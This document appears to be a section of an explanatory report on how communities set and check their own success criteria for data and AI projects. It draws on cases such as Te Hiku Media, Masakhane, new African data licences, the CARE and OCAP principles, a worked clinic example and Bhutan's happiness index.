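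Even a government that consults widely must choose one set of priorities for the whole country. Peru's high use of AI doesn't show whether Quechua speakers can use the tools in Quechua, and a majority in Lima might reasonably vote for the growth track without thinking about those speakers. A village that runs its own data project can choose a test of success that would never win a national vote.

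One partial fix would be to move a few measures of rights, such as disclosure and appeals, from the optional tracks into the common foundations. Governments would lose some of their freedom to choose, which is the scorecard's main attraction. But the people an automated system harms are often not the ones who chose the track, and this change would let them compare their government with others on the measures that affect them.

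## How have communities judged their own data science?

A group that runs a data project for its members might judge it by whether learners can search old recordings in their grandparents' language. Tests like this are locally defined success criteria, chosen by the people a project is meant to serve. Most of the evidence about them comes from small interview studies and the projects' own supporters.

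### Fourteen partnerships, two working tools

For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people about 14 partnerships between AI teams and community organisations. The organisations were non-profits, government agencies and international bodies working on issues such as crop prices, refugees and child malnutrition. Only two of the 14 partnerships put a tool into use.

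The AI teams mostly judged their work by how accurate a model was and whether they could publish it. The organisations cared more about how many people used the tool, how much staff time it saved, and whether they could maintain it after the AI team left. One participant, whose organisation had worked with a university on a model for Indigenous languages, said publication was "not a priority for us" because the organisation cared about how many people in the community used the model. The project led to papers, but the community didn't adopt the model.

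High accuracy can also be misleading. Students on a summer programme built a model to help a government agency decide which environmental complaints were most urgent, and reported accuracy above 90%. The agency's project manager suspected overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the quirks of its training examples and would do worse on new ones.

One of the two deployed tools was a chatbot that answered farmers' questions and reduced the staff's manual work. The organisation had insisted on training, so its staff could keep the chatbot running after the university left. The other tool helped government agencies detect misinformation during elections. It used a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. The organisation preferred this to a "very high-end AI tool" that only highly trained analysts could have operated. The agencies could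 use the regression, although a research lab would probably have struggled to publish a paper about it.

Many of the failures were due to funding. A technology company offered one organisation three months of help from a student team, then picked an idea that wasn't the organisation's priority. The students published their model, but nobody used it because the money had run out. Another participant took about a thousand measurements of grass to train a model of grassland quality, but the technical support ended after a year with nothing deployed.

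Participants often lowered their expectations as a project went on. Some came to value what they had learned, while others came to value the publicity, which could help with the next grant application. These benefits can be real, but a group can call almost any project a success if it changes its criteria after seeing the result. This is a good reason to write the criteria down at the start.

The study is too small to show how often such partnerships fail. Lin and colleagues wrote to 50 organisations, found through English-language websites and reports, and 14 replied. Even if the 14 projects had been a random sample, the true rate of deployment could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. Well-publicised projects were more likely to be included, so the sample may overstate success. But some projects were still under way and may have been deployed since. Lin and colleagues interviewed only the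 organisations' staff, so the AI teams, farmers and refugees could not give their side.

Lin and colleagues point out that in both successful projects the organisation was involved from the start, shared the leadership and got training. In seven of the 14 projects, the interviewees had started the partnership on their organisation's behalf, and both deployed tools came from those seven. Both successes would fall in that half about 23% of the time even if it made no difference who started a project, so the pattern is plausible but could easily be luck.

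### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech technology

Te Hiku Media, a charitable community broadcaster in New Zealand, chose its own goal. According to *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022), it "belongs to and serves Māori". It wanted software to transcribe its decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, so that learners could search them.

Software like that needs many hours of speech with matching text. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on public participation in AI, reports that Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours in ten days in 2018. Te Hiku used recordings like these to build speech recognition. In 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia, whose hardware Te Hiku uses, reported that the system was 92% accurate at transcribing te reo and 82% accurate when speakers mixed te reo and English. Those are good results for a language with little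 training data, but they don't show how many learners use the transcripts.

Te Hiku also treated control of the recordings as part of success. *Power to the People?* describes how the community had to stop companies from getting the data, and refused to share it to protect its right to decide for itself. The community was claiming data sovereignty, a people's or community's authority over how data about it is collected, used and shared. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) explains that, for Māori, this means holding anyone who uses Māori data to Māori standards and laws. Te Hiku applied this principle in a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which the benefits of using the data should return to the people it came from.

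Control is an unusual test of success because a project can pass it without building anything. In Namibia, for example, volunteers produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. According to Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025), in *The Esethu Framework*, the team couldn't release them because no licence would have ensured that the people who created the data benefited. The community kept control of its sentences, but other developers couldn't use them to build anything for Oshindonga speakers.

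Keeping recordings private also doesn't stop others from finding similar material elsewhere. OpenAI's paper on its 2022 speech model, Whisper, lists 1,381 hours of audio classed as Māori in the training data, more than four times what the volunteers recorded in 2018. Te Hiku's refusal protected the recordings that people had entrusted to it and kept a working system in Māori hands, but it could not give Māori control over every use of their language.

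### Masakhane and the value of a published paper

Masakhane is a network of researchers and volunteers who have worked on language technology for African languages since 2019. Its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. The members choose their own research questions and count it as a success when Africans lead the work and people with no formal training contribute. In 2020 they published benchmarks, or standard tests, of translation quality for more than 30 languages. People checked the translations for about a third of these languages.

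*Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) describes four Masakhane projects. One produced scientific texts in six African languages, which could help universities translate their publications. Another marked the names in texts so that software can learn to recognise them, and a third compiled a list of words used in hate speech. Masakhane released the results of all four under Creative Commons licences that let anyone use the data, including for profit, as long as they credit the makers. One of the licences also requires users to share their changes on the same terms. Unlike Te Hiku, which kept its recordings from companies, Masakhane wanted as many people as possible to build on its work.

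Masakhane also complicates the contrast that Lin and colleagues draw between papers and usefulness, because many of its members are researchers, for whom a published paper can be a local goal. Ro'ya, a similar African group for computer vision (software that interprets images), makes this case in *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa*. Omotayo, Gamal and colleagues (2023) found that African institutions contributed only 0.06% of papers in the field's leading journals and conferences over ten years. They accept that some people think a decolonised field shouldn't judge itself by those venues, but argue that publishing there brings scholarships, grants and attention, and that African researchers who ignored the venues would lose these first.

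A paper may help a researcher's career without helping anyone else. Omotayo, Gamal and colleagues say it is unknown whether African research on computer vision matches the most urgent needs of African communities. In a follow-up, *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa*, Omotayo, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2024) catalogued 129 African image datasets and found that plants, forests and farming were the most common subjects. This suggests that researchers care about local problems, but a dataset of diseased leaves helps a farmer only if someone turns it into a tool the farmer can use.

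### Licences that treat users differently

Several people from Masakhane have since helped to write stricter licences. The argument for them is that an ordinary open licence gives everyone the same permission, but a company with huge computing power benefits more because it can turn a free dataset into a product much faster than a start-up in Nairobi can. Okorie and Omino compare this with a South African copyright case, in which the Constitutional Court held that the law could not require blind readers to get permission for accessible copies as if they were in the same position as sighted readers.

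Okorie and Omino illustrate the problem with a story. Four African researchers and their partners create data for 20 languages, and their funder releases it with no restrictions. A global technology company then uses it to build a translation tool that costs too much for the schools and community centres that had contributed. The story draws on conversations the two authors had between 2019 and 2024, but they don't present it as a documented case.

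In response, they and other researchers launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) in September 2024. It is one of several attempts to set different terms for different users.

| Terms | Who can use the data free of charge | Who has to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons Zero (CC0) | Everyone | No one |
| NOODL | Users in Africa and other developing countries | Users in high-income countries, who must provide a benefit that the dataset's makers specify |
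| Esethu licence | Anyone, for non-commercial use; African companies, for any use they agree with the data's holders | Other companies, which must pay a fee |
| NaijaVoices' terms | Anyone, for non-commercial use | Any commercial user, who must get a waiver |

A university in Germany could provide the NOODL benefit in forms other than money, such as offering computing time or training, or bringing the people who made the data into its own project. The terms of NaijaVoices, a Nigerian group, appear with Mozilla Data Collective's *Everyday Interactions in Ibọnọ and Obolo Languages*, a dataset of two Nigerian languages.

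NOODL counts any country below the World Bank's high-income line as developing. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, points out that this frees Chinese AI companies from providing any benefit, although their size gives them much the same advantage as American ones. A small university in Uruguay, a high-income country, would have to provide a benefit. NOODL was meant to protect communities from unequal power, but it relies on average income, which is a poor guide to the power of a particular company.

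The Esethu licence from Lelapa AI, a South African company, instead distinguishes African businesses from others. A business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African.

Published summaries of NOODL also differ on what users in developing countries can do. Okorie and Omino write that these users can sell products made from the data only outside Africa and other developing countries, so that communities don't pay for tools built on their own speech. CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre that helped to draft the licence, tells the same users on its *NOODL* page to keep the data within developing countries. Tarkowski says the licence has no general limit on commercial use. Okorie and Omino's version would stop a start-up in Kisumu from selling a Dholuo dictation app to local clinics, while the other two seem to allow it.

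### What the new licences have achieved

The first people to use NOODL were speakers of Dholuo, a language with about five million speakers in Kenya. Maseno University reports that the Dholuo community "has been chosen" to help create and test a new licence with the Mozilla Foundation, so the idea for the pilot came at least partly from outside the community. But within the pilot, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam*, community representatives learned how the licensing options differed and helped to select NOODL for a speech dataset made in October and November 2025.

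In a review commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski described NOODL in April 2026 as a single licence applied to a single dataset. By then, at least one other dataset used the licence. Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), released that January, contains over 350 short radio clips from northern Uganda. The clips are in English, with local languages to follow.

Two small datasets can't show whether the licence works. Tarkowski finds the benefit-sharing terms underdeveloped and asks what a community could do if a company broke them. A company can also avoid the terms by using other data. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours of Dholuo recordings with no restrictions, and Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces an openly licensed speech collection that includes Dholuo. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech in Dholuo and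 four other Kenyan languages. DhoNam's makers can bargain with a company only if they have something it can't get free elsewhere, such as a dialect or subject that the other collections lack. The community may still value having chosen its own terms, even if nobody pays.

Rajab and colleagues tried out the Esethu licence with ten hours of isiXhosa speech, read aloud by eight paid speakers. Training an existing speech model on this data cut its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, from 35.6% to 31%. That is a useful gain from so little data, though the test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, and the model still gets almost one word in three wrong.

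The licence also requires all income from commercial users to go towards making more data in isiXhosa or other African languages, which would create paid work for speakers. Rajab and colleagues project that this could expand the dataset from ten hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the dataset's production cost and grows by 20% a quarter. At the original cost per hour, this income would pay for only about 1.6 extra hours in the first year. The projection must depend on other assumptions, such as much cheaper recording or far more customers, and it shouldn't count as evidence that the model pays for itself.

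Rajab and colleagues say their approach keeps ownership with the communities who speak the language. But in the extracts they print from the commercial agreement, the income goes to one of the two parties. Nothing in those extracts gives isiXhosa speakers a vote on how to spend it, so they could benefit from the arrangement without having any control over it.

### Who benefits from sharing African data?

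In *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa*, Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when outsiders set the terms for data sharing. They interviewed ten African data experts from universities, governments, start-ups and think tanks, and wrote fictional stories based on problems that came up in at least three interviews. Fictionalizing the accounts protected people who might face retaliation, but readers can't check the events or tell how common they are.

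In one story, a European charity wants to improve a community's access to clean water. It holds a few meetings, then pays people the equivalent of $5 each to answer questions about their income, household and water use. The charity publishes a paper at a leading conference, with predictions of which areas are most at risk of water-related disease. Many people in those areas belong to marginalised ethnic groups, and the charity has also passed household data to the government.

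The charity could reasonably call this a success, since it got a good response, a respected publication and perhaps a better water supply. The community might judge it a failure even if the water improved. A map of disease risk can harm a whole group without identifying anyone in it, so removing names from the results wouldn't have solved the problem.

In another story, a researcher uses a grant from a foreign foundation to collect genetic and business data from livestock farmers. When the grant ends, a research team starts a for-profit company with the data, which is now stored in a university data centre in the foundation's country. The farmers had no agreement about what would happen after the grant. To judge a project like this, someone would have to revisit it a few years later, when most funders have stopped asking questions.

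Abebe and colleagues trace these outcomes to unequal power. They cite research on Zambia, where foreign funders provide up to 90% of the money for health research and local researchers have little room to negotiate. Within a project, the people who design a survey usually have more say than those who carry it out or answer it. The imbalance isn't always between rich and poor countries. In one story, a doctoral student from another African country can't persuade farmers to provide soil samples because they fear the government will use the information to claim their land, as an earlier apartheid regime did.

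Abebe and colleagues think people like those farmers often have good reasons to refuse, and that outsiders too often call them uncooperative or blame their lack of training. The amount of data a project collects or shares is therefore a poor measure of its success. A project that gathered fewer samples but gave farmers a firm guarantee about their land might deserve a higher rating.

Refusing to share data can also do harm. The same student's colleague might want to record violence against women in a country that keeps no figures on it, another situation that Abebe and colleagues describe. If nobody collects the data, officials can go on ignoring the problem. The stories are a good reason to agree in advance on who will see the data and what they can do with it, but a weaker reason to keep it closed.

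### CARE and OCAP as practical tests

Indigenous groups have written their own principles for data. First Nations in Canada began developing OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, after researchers had long taken information from them and given little back. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in response to an earlier set, FAIR, which covers how scientists should make data easy to find and reuse but not who gains from it.

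Both sets of principles are broad. The table suggests one practical test for each element, though these tests aren't part of CARE or OCAP.

| Element | What it means | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
| **CARE:** Collective benefit | The community as a whole gains from the data | Count the members who used the resulting service last month, and compare the number with a target set before work began |
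| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples govern data about them | Have the community's chosen body refuse a proposed use, and check that the refusal holds |
| Responsibility | Those who use the data support the community's skills, languages and relationships | Ask trained members to update the tool without help from the outside team |
| Ethics | Users minimise harm, now and in future uses | Show the findings to the people they could harm before publication, and record what changed |
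| **OCAP:** Ownership | The community owns its information collectively | Read the contract to see whether it names the community's own institution as the owner |
| Control | First Nations direct every stage of research about them | Check who approved the research question, and whether they did so before data collection started |
| Access | A community can get its own data, wherever it is held | Have a member request the data, and time the response |
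| Possession | The community physically holds the data | Find out where the data is stored, and whether the community could delete it without the host's permission |

The same project can pass one of these tests and fail another. Google says its partners in WAXAL keep ownership of the data they collected, which would meet a basic ownership test if the partners represent the speakers. But an open licence lets anyone reuse the recordings, so the partners couldn't stop reuse if they later objected. The livestock project would fail the possession test and probably the control test, even if the new company's advice helped farmers.

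OCAP is mainly about authority, so a First Nation could satisfy all four elements with a database that nobody uses. CARE also covers benefit and harm, so it is more useful for judging whether a project was worth doing. But benefit is harder to check than possession. A community can find out where its data is stored, but its members can disagree for years about whether a language app helped their children.

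First Nations wrote OCAP for themselves, and the alliance wrote CARE for Indigenous peoples in general. A Kenyan farming cooperative could learn from both, but it might care more about crop prices than about where a server is. A funder that required every local group to meet all eight tests would be choosing people's priorities for them, which is what critics object to in the readiness indices.

### Where the criteria agree and where they differ

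Communities in very different places wanted tools that their own members would use and could keep running. The organisations that Lin and colleagues studied asked for training, Te Hiku built its own system, and Masakhane taught newcomers by involving them in research. Communities also wanted a say before the work began. One participant in Lin and colleagues' study hoped that researchers would "come to us first" and ask what the organisation needed. The people in Abebe and colleagues' stories would have benefited from being asked the same question.

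Like these communities, most governments want skilled workers and software that people use. The larger difference is over whether people can refuse to have their data used. A country can rise in most AI readiness indices even if the people who supplied its language data had no say in how companies used it.

Communities disagree about how open data should be. Masakhane and Te Hiku both wanted people to shape the technology in their own languages, but Masakhane shared its data and Te Hiku guarded it. The difference may partly reflect their circumstances. Many African languages had almost no technology, so sharing data could bring in badly needed help. Te Hiku already had a valuable archive, a team that could use it, and companies that wanted it.

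The licences also define the community differently. Te Hiku's licence puts Māori first, NOODL favours developing countries, and Esethu favours Africa. Under Esethu, a company in Cairo could get isiXhosa recordings free while one in Madrid would have to pay, even if neither employed anyone who spoke isiXhosa. A wider definition makes it easier for African businesses to work together, but it gives isiXhosa speakers less of a special claim. There is also a separate dispute over who can speak for them.

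Accuracy and publications can be local criteria as well as outside ones. Publishing a paper did little for the organisation that wanted an Indigenous language model in daily use, but it can win a young Ghanaian researcher a scholarship. The organisations in Lin and colleagues' study valued accuracy less than usefulness, but a transcription tool that gets one word in three wrong is little use to an isiXhosa-speaking nurse, no matter who owns the recordings.

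## How can a community set criteria that can be checked, and what can go wrong?

Before a project starts, a community can write down what would count as success, how to measure it, and what will happen if the project falls short. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies), a way to involve affected people in every stage of an AI project.

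PACT rests on the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges a policy by what people are able to do and be. For example, a clinic may admit everyone but still do little for a patient who can't make herself understood there. Bondi and colleagues conclude that the people affected should decide which capabilities matter and judge whether the project delivered them. They reject the easier tests of adding up everyone's gains, which can hide harm to a minority, and asking only whether things got better overall, which can make a project that deepened an inequality look like progress.

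Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argue in *Decolonial AI* that colonial patterns of power, including the power to decide what counts as knowledge, have outlived colonial rule. They see this as a reason to develop AI together with the people it affects. They want developers to question whose values a system carries, to learn from those people as well as teach them, and to build lasting ties based on solidarity rather than charity.

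American health systems used a program to choose patients for extra care. It predicted need from past medical spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the program selected Black patients less often. If patients had helped design it, they might have objected to using spending as the measure. But outside researchers found the fault by analysing records, so the case supports independent checks at least as much as co-development. Mohamed and colleagues see risks in their own theory, such as dividing the world too neatly into the West and the rest, or speaking for oppressed people instead of listening to them.

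### Six decisions to make before the work starts

PACT consists of open questions because Bondi and colleagues feared that a yes-or-no checklist would let weak projects win approval too easily. They also don't endorse any method of measurement. The procedure below turns their questions into six decisions and adds measures and thresholds, so that an outsider can check the result.

1. Decide who takes part. List every group that the project will affect, find at least one member of each, and pay them for their time.
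2. Agree on the problem and whether it needs AI. Compare the AI tool with an alternative that doesn't use AI, and let the group turn the project down.
3. State the change people want in their own lives, such as being able to describe their symptoms in the language they speak at home.
4. Choose a measure and a threshold. Record the starting level first, so that everyone can see how much has changed.
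5. Set conditions for stopping. Bondi and colleagues want community representatives to have the power to end a project. They also recommend starting small and expanding only when the system meets agreed conditions, as Germany does with test routes for self-driving cars.
6. Name the people who will review the result, and set a date. They should not have built the tool or paid for it.

People will often disagree at the second or third step. Bondi and colleagues warn against settling this with a simple vote, because a majority could approve a polluting factory beside a river over the objections of the people who live there. They prefer discussion that looks for decisions everyone can reasonably accept, and cite vTaiwan, a programme that used an online platform to find common ground on new laws. Sometimes there won't be any common ground. If a community accepts elephant hunting and the designers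 want to prevent it, the designers should find that out early and may have to abandon the project.

### A speech tool for a clinic

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, and 600 of them speak a minority language at home. Only one nurse speaks it, so 150 of the 600 (25%) get a consultation in their own language. A university offers a tool that transcribes what patients say and translates it for nurses who don't speak the language.

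The clinic sets up a panel of patients, nurses and village health workers. It includes people from the valley, where 480 of the 600 patients live, and from the hills, where the other 120 speak a different dialect. The panel considers hiring two interpreters for about what the tool would cost. They would work only during the day, but would raise the share of patients served in their own language to 60%. The panel decides to try the tool because it could also work at night, but requires it to do clearly better than the interpreters would, so it sets a threshold of 70%.

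The panel measures accuracy by the word error rate. If a patient says 200 words and the tool gets 16 wrong, misses 8 and adds 4, the rate is 28 ÷ 200, or 14%.

| Measure | Threshold | Result after six months | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate on recordings from the clinic | 15% or less | 14% | Pass |
| Minority-language patients served in their own language | 70% or more | 45% (270 of 600) | Fail |
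| Complaints resolved within 14 days | 90% or more | 60% (12 of 20) | Fail |
| Faults that local staff repair within two days without outside help | At least 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Fail |

The tool fails the panel's test because it lets 120 more patients a month speak their own language, while interpreters would have reached 210 more. It has still done some good, and the university could truthfully publish a paper about an accurate tool for a neglected language.

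Part of the problem is that the tool often breaks down and the staff can't fix it. The average error rate also hid a difference between dialects. The tool's error rate was 9% for valley speakers and 34% for hill speakers. Valley speakers supplied 80% of the words in the test recordings, so the average was (0.8 × 9) + (0.2 × 34), or 14%. Only 18 of the 120 hill patients (15%) got a consultation in their own language. The panel should have set an error limit for each dialect.

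The panel also needs a separate check for dangerous mistakes, because the word error rate counts every word equally. Leaving out "not" when a patient says she is not allergic to penicillin adds only one error to the count. With the patients' permission, bilingual reviewers could read 100 transcripts a month and count the errors that might have changed someone's treatment.

Testing only five repairs makes the result less reliable. Staff who can fix 80% of faults would fix fewer than two out of five less than 1% of the time, so a result of one in five is a clear failure. But the same staff would miss the four-in-five threshold about 26% of the time by chance. After a near miss, the clinic should test more repairs before cancelling anything.

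Before the trial, the panel agreed to switch the tool off immediately if anyone outside the clinic obtained a recording without the patient's permission. It also agreed that if the tool failed a review, the university would have three months to fix the problems, after which the clinic would spend the money on interpreters. The reviewers are a nurse from another district and a statistician whom the panel chose. They present the results at a public meeting in both dialects, since a written report would exclude patients who can't read.

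### How Bhutan measures happiness

Bhutan has chosen its own criteria for national success. Its king declared in 1972 that "Gross National Happiness" mattered more than gross national product, and the 2008 constitution requires the state to promote the conditions for it. Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2012) explain in *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index* how the Centre for Bhutan Studies turned this aim into a number for the government.

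The index has nine equally weighted domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, culture, good governance, community vitality, ecology and living standards. They contain 33 indicators, each with a sufficiency threshold (a level that counts as enough), such as six years of schooling, eight hours of sleep, or an income of 1.5 times the national poverty line. Exceeding a threshold earns no extra credit. A person counts as happy if they reach the thresholds for indicators that carry at least 66% of the total weight.

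The formula is:

GNH = share of people who are happy + (share who are not yet happy × the average share of weighted indicators on which they have enough)

The latest GNH Index score comes from a 2022 survey of 11,052 people. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment* calculates it as 0.4808 + (0.5192 × 0.5789) = 0.781. The score was 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015.

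On the centre's figures, the average Bhutanese has enough of about 65% of what the index covers, not the 78% that a score of 0.781 might suggest. The score is higher because the formula treats everyone who reaches the 66% line as having enough of everything. Lifting one person from 65% to 66% therefore raises the score more than lifting someone from 40% to 50%, so a government trying to raise its score would do best to help people just below the line.

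Although the index measures more than income, 59% of the richest fifth of Bhutanese count as happy, about twice the share of the poorest fifth (29%). OPHI, an Oxford research centre on poverty that worked on the index, still says in *Beyond GDP* (2023) that the results challenge the assumption of a strong link between income and happiness.

Bhutan supplied the goal and the domains, and many of the indicators are local. One covers 13 traditional crafts. Another, which makes up 40% of the ecology domain, covers damage by wild animals, a problem villagers raised in consultations. Karma Ura, who heads the centre, writes that the thresholds came from international norms, national standards and consultation.

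The Bhutanese team adapted a method of calculation that Sabina Alkire of Oxford and James Foster of George Washington University had developed to measure poverty. The mental health indicator uses a standard foreign questionnaire. Canada's International Development Research Centre, which has also helped pay for two of the AI indices, funded the analysis of the 2010 survey, and Japan's aid agency supported the 2022 survey. Even with foreign methods and funding, Bhutan still measured local concerns such as wild boar raiding crops.

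The centre's first attempt, in 2008, failed because it counted people as happy only if they had enough on all 72 indicators, and nobody did. Requiring a pass on every criterion makes sense when there are four, as at the clinic, but not when there are 72. Ura and colleagues chose the 66% rule partly because people differ. An old farmer may not need schooling to be happy, and an atheist won't pray. The OECD's *Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) Index* points out that the rule lets people opt out of indicators they don't value.

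### Who speaks for the community?

One of Bhutan's indicators covers *driglam namzha*, a code of dress and etiquette that developed in the country's fortress-monasteries. People reach the threshold only if they say the code is important and think its practice is getting stronger (Ura, Alkire and Zangmo, 2012, *GNH and GNH Index*).

In January 1989 the king ordered every citizen to follow this code. The order covered the Nepali-speaking, mostly Hindu people of the south, who had never worn the required clothes. According to Human Rights Watch, the government removed Nepali from southern schools a month later. In a census held only in the south in 1988, officials had recognised ethnic Nepalis as citizens only if they had papers proving that they lived in Bhutan in 1958, and didn't accept papers from 1957 or 1959 instead.

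After mass protests in 1990, the authorities detained thousands of people and forced many others to leave. One refugee recalled an official telling him to smile for a photograph when his family signed a "voluntary migration form". By 2007 more than 106,000 refugees were living in camps in Nepal, equal to about a sixth of Bhutan's population.

Bhutan's rulers said they were protecting a small culture from illegal immigration. They had seen the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim join India in 1975, after a referendum in which Nepali migrants played a large part. The fear may have been sincere, but the policy is an extreme case of elite capture, in which a powerful group presents its own priorities as everyone's. *Power to the People?* describes an earlier case, in which British officials in Africa ruled through local chiefs in the 1920s and presented this as local participation.

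The happiness index does little to penalise Nepali speakers. *Driglam namzha* carries only 2.2% of the weight, fluency in any mother tongue counts, and so does literacy in Nepali. The worse problem is that the survey covers only people living in Bhutan, so the national average can go up if a government drives out an unhappy minority.

The published results also make it hard to see how the remaining Nepali speakers are doing. The 2010 analysis breaks the results down by district, sex, age and occupation, but not by ethnicity. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that the 2017 census had no questions on ethnicity, language or religion, so even the size of the minority is unknown. In 2022 the southern districts of Samtse and Sarpang scored below the national figure, at 0.731 and 0.760, while Tsirang scored above it, at 0.797. But district scores are a poor measure of how Nepali speakers are doing,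 because the government has resettled other Bhutanese on land in the south that belonged to refugees.

Results for the code of etiquette still affect policy. The score fell by 12.2 points between 2015 and 2022, and the prime minister wanted to realign policy to restore it, according to Asia News Network (2023). People whose families the state punished for not following the code might welcome the fall.

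The expulsions came almost two decades before the first index, so the index did not cause them. An outside standard might not have done better, since a country's World Bank income group does not show who has been driven out. But Bhutan shows that a government can consult villagers, choose thoughtful criteria and report steady progress while a large group has no say. The clinic would have the same problem if its panel included only valley people. To avoid this, each affected group should choose its own representative, and the reviewers should publish results for each group and interview people who stopped using the service.

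### People may ask for too little

People who have gone without something for a long time may stop hoping for it. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Sen's best-known example is a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally worse off. Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who expressed no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it.

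Most patients at the clinic might likewise say they are satisfied and set a threshold of 30% if they have always relied on a grandchild to interpret. Bondi and colleagues cite Sen's point that people might want different things in better circumstances.

Ura and colleagues tried to deal with this in Bhutan by giving people's ratings of their own health only 10% of the weight in the health domain. They also looked for signs of adaptation and saw none, since rural and older people rated their health lower than urban and younger people did. This shows that the ratings reflect some real differences in health, but they may understate those differences, because villagers in poor health could still be rating it too highly.

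Experts can also misuse the idea of adaptive preferences. If they can dismiss any modest answer as a product of deprivation, they can overrule people whenever they disagree with them. It is safer to show people more alternatives before they decide. For example, the clinic's panel could visit a hospital that has interpreters before setting its threshold. If the members still chose 30%, the university should accept that, but the reviewers should record how many patients are served as well as how satisfied the patients say they are.

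### Being asked without having a say

Developers can hold many meetings, claim to have heard every side, and still do what they had planned. *Power to the People?* draws on Sherry Arnstein, who wrote that participation without a transfer of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who organise public participation in machine learning projects. The organisers usually prioritised a tool's intended users, such as doctors, over the people it would affect. One said they were "nowhere near having patients participate" in developing algorithms. To find participants, the organisers relied heavily on organisations they already knew, which helps build trust but can leave out people those organisations overlook. Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects with a reputation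 for good collaboration, so ordinary projects may do worse.

A good test of participants' power is whether they have changed something the developers wanted to keep. The clinic's panel could have chosen interpreters at the start, and it can still end the project after the review. If the university could overrule both decisions, the panel would only be advisory and should be described that way.

Participation also takes time, and a sick patient may reasonably prefer to leave decisions about software to others. People should get a decent service without having to attend a series of meetings. A small paid panel, with an easy way for everyone else to object, takes less of people's time and may represent them better than a large open meeting that only confident people attend.

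### Generous marking

A group that sets its own criteria and judges whether it has met them has a reason to be generous. After a failed review, the clinic could lose its grant and the panel members could lose their fees. Even an honest group can choose a threshold that makes its results look good. Using the same survey, Asia News Network reported that 93.6% of Bhutanese were happy in 2022, while OPHI put the figure at 48.1%. The higher figure includes people whom the index calls "narrowly happy", who have enough on 50% to 65% of the weighted indicators.

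Ura and colleagues had already set their threshold at 66% for the 2010 index, and keeping it makes the results comparable, even though neither threshold is the correct one. The clinic's panel can protect itself in the same way by publishing its thresholds before the trial and the raw counts afterwards. Anyone who thinks 70% was too easy can then apply a stricter threshold to the counts. Independent reviewers also help, but only if the people they review can't dismiss them.

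Outsiders can also be lenient. A university that wants a publication or a funder that wants a success story might prefer to report the 14% error rate and leave out the rest.

### A shared minimum with local aims

Funders have a good reason to want to compare projects, because they can't spend the same money on two of them. If every community chooses its own tests, a funder can't tell whether a clinic that served 45% of its patients did better than a farming service that halved the time farmers wait for advice. The adaptive scorecard for countries has the same weakness.

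One remedy is to hold every project to a short set of standards and let each community choose its own aims. Medical research has a similar arrangement. Mohamed and colleagues describe how researchers adopted three minimum principles after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study: respect for people's choices, doing good while limiting harm, and sharing risks fairly. Scientists still choose what to study within those limits, although some continue to break them. Participatory AI had no agreed minimum when *Power to the People?* came out in 2022.

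A minimum for community projects could require that:

- every affected group chooses its own representative;
- people can refuse to take part, or withdraw their data, without losing the service;
- reviewers publish results for each group, and no group falls below an agreed level;
- people can complain to someone outside the project.

At the clinic, this would catch a failure that the local aim alone would miss. Suppose the university improves the tool for valley speakers, so that 432 of them get a consultation in their own language, but still only 18 of the 120 hill patients do. In total, 450 of 600 patients, or 75%, get one, which passes the panel's 70% threshold. If the minimum also required at least 50% in every group, the tool would fail, because only 15% of hill patients get one.

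Each standard would have to be met separately, not averaged with the others. Under Bhutan's 66% rule, a person could miss every threshold for health, governance and community life and still count as happy. That may be a reasonable way to allow for different tastes, but it is unsuitable for protecting rights.

The minimum also allows communities to disagree about sharing data. Te Hiku Media guards its recordings and Masakhane shares its data. Both could meet a standard that requires consent, but one that required open data would exclude Te Hiku.

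Funders could see which projects met the minimum and compare costs between projects with similar aims, such as two clinics that both want to serve patients in their own language. They would still have to decide whether a clinic or a farming service deserved the money, and using a single score would only make that judgment harder to see.

Someone also has to write the minimum, and Sen and Nussbaum disagree on how to do this. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities for everyone, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. Bondi and colleagues side with Sen. A short minimum is a compromise, because it mostly protects people's ability to take part in the discussion and to object afterwards. But if funders wrote it alone and kept adding to it, it would become another outside index.

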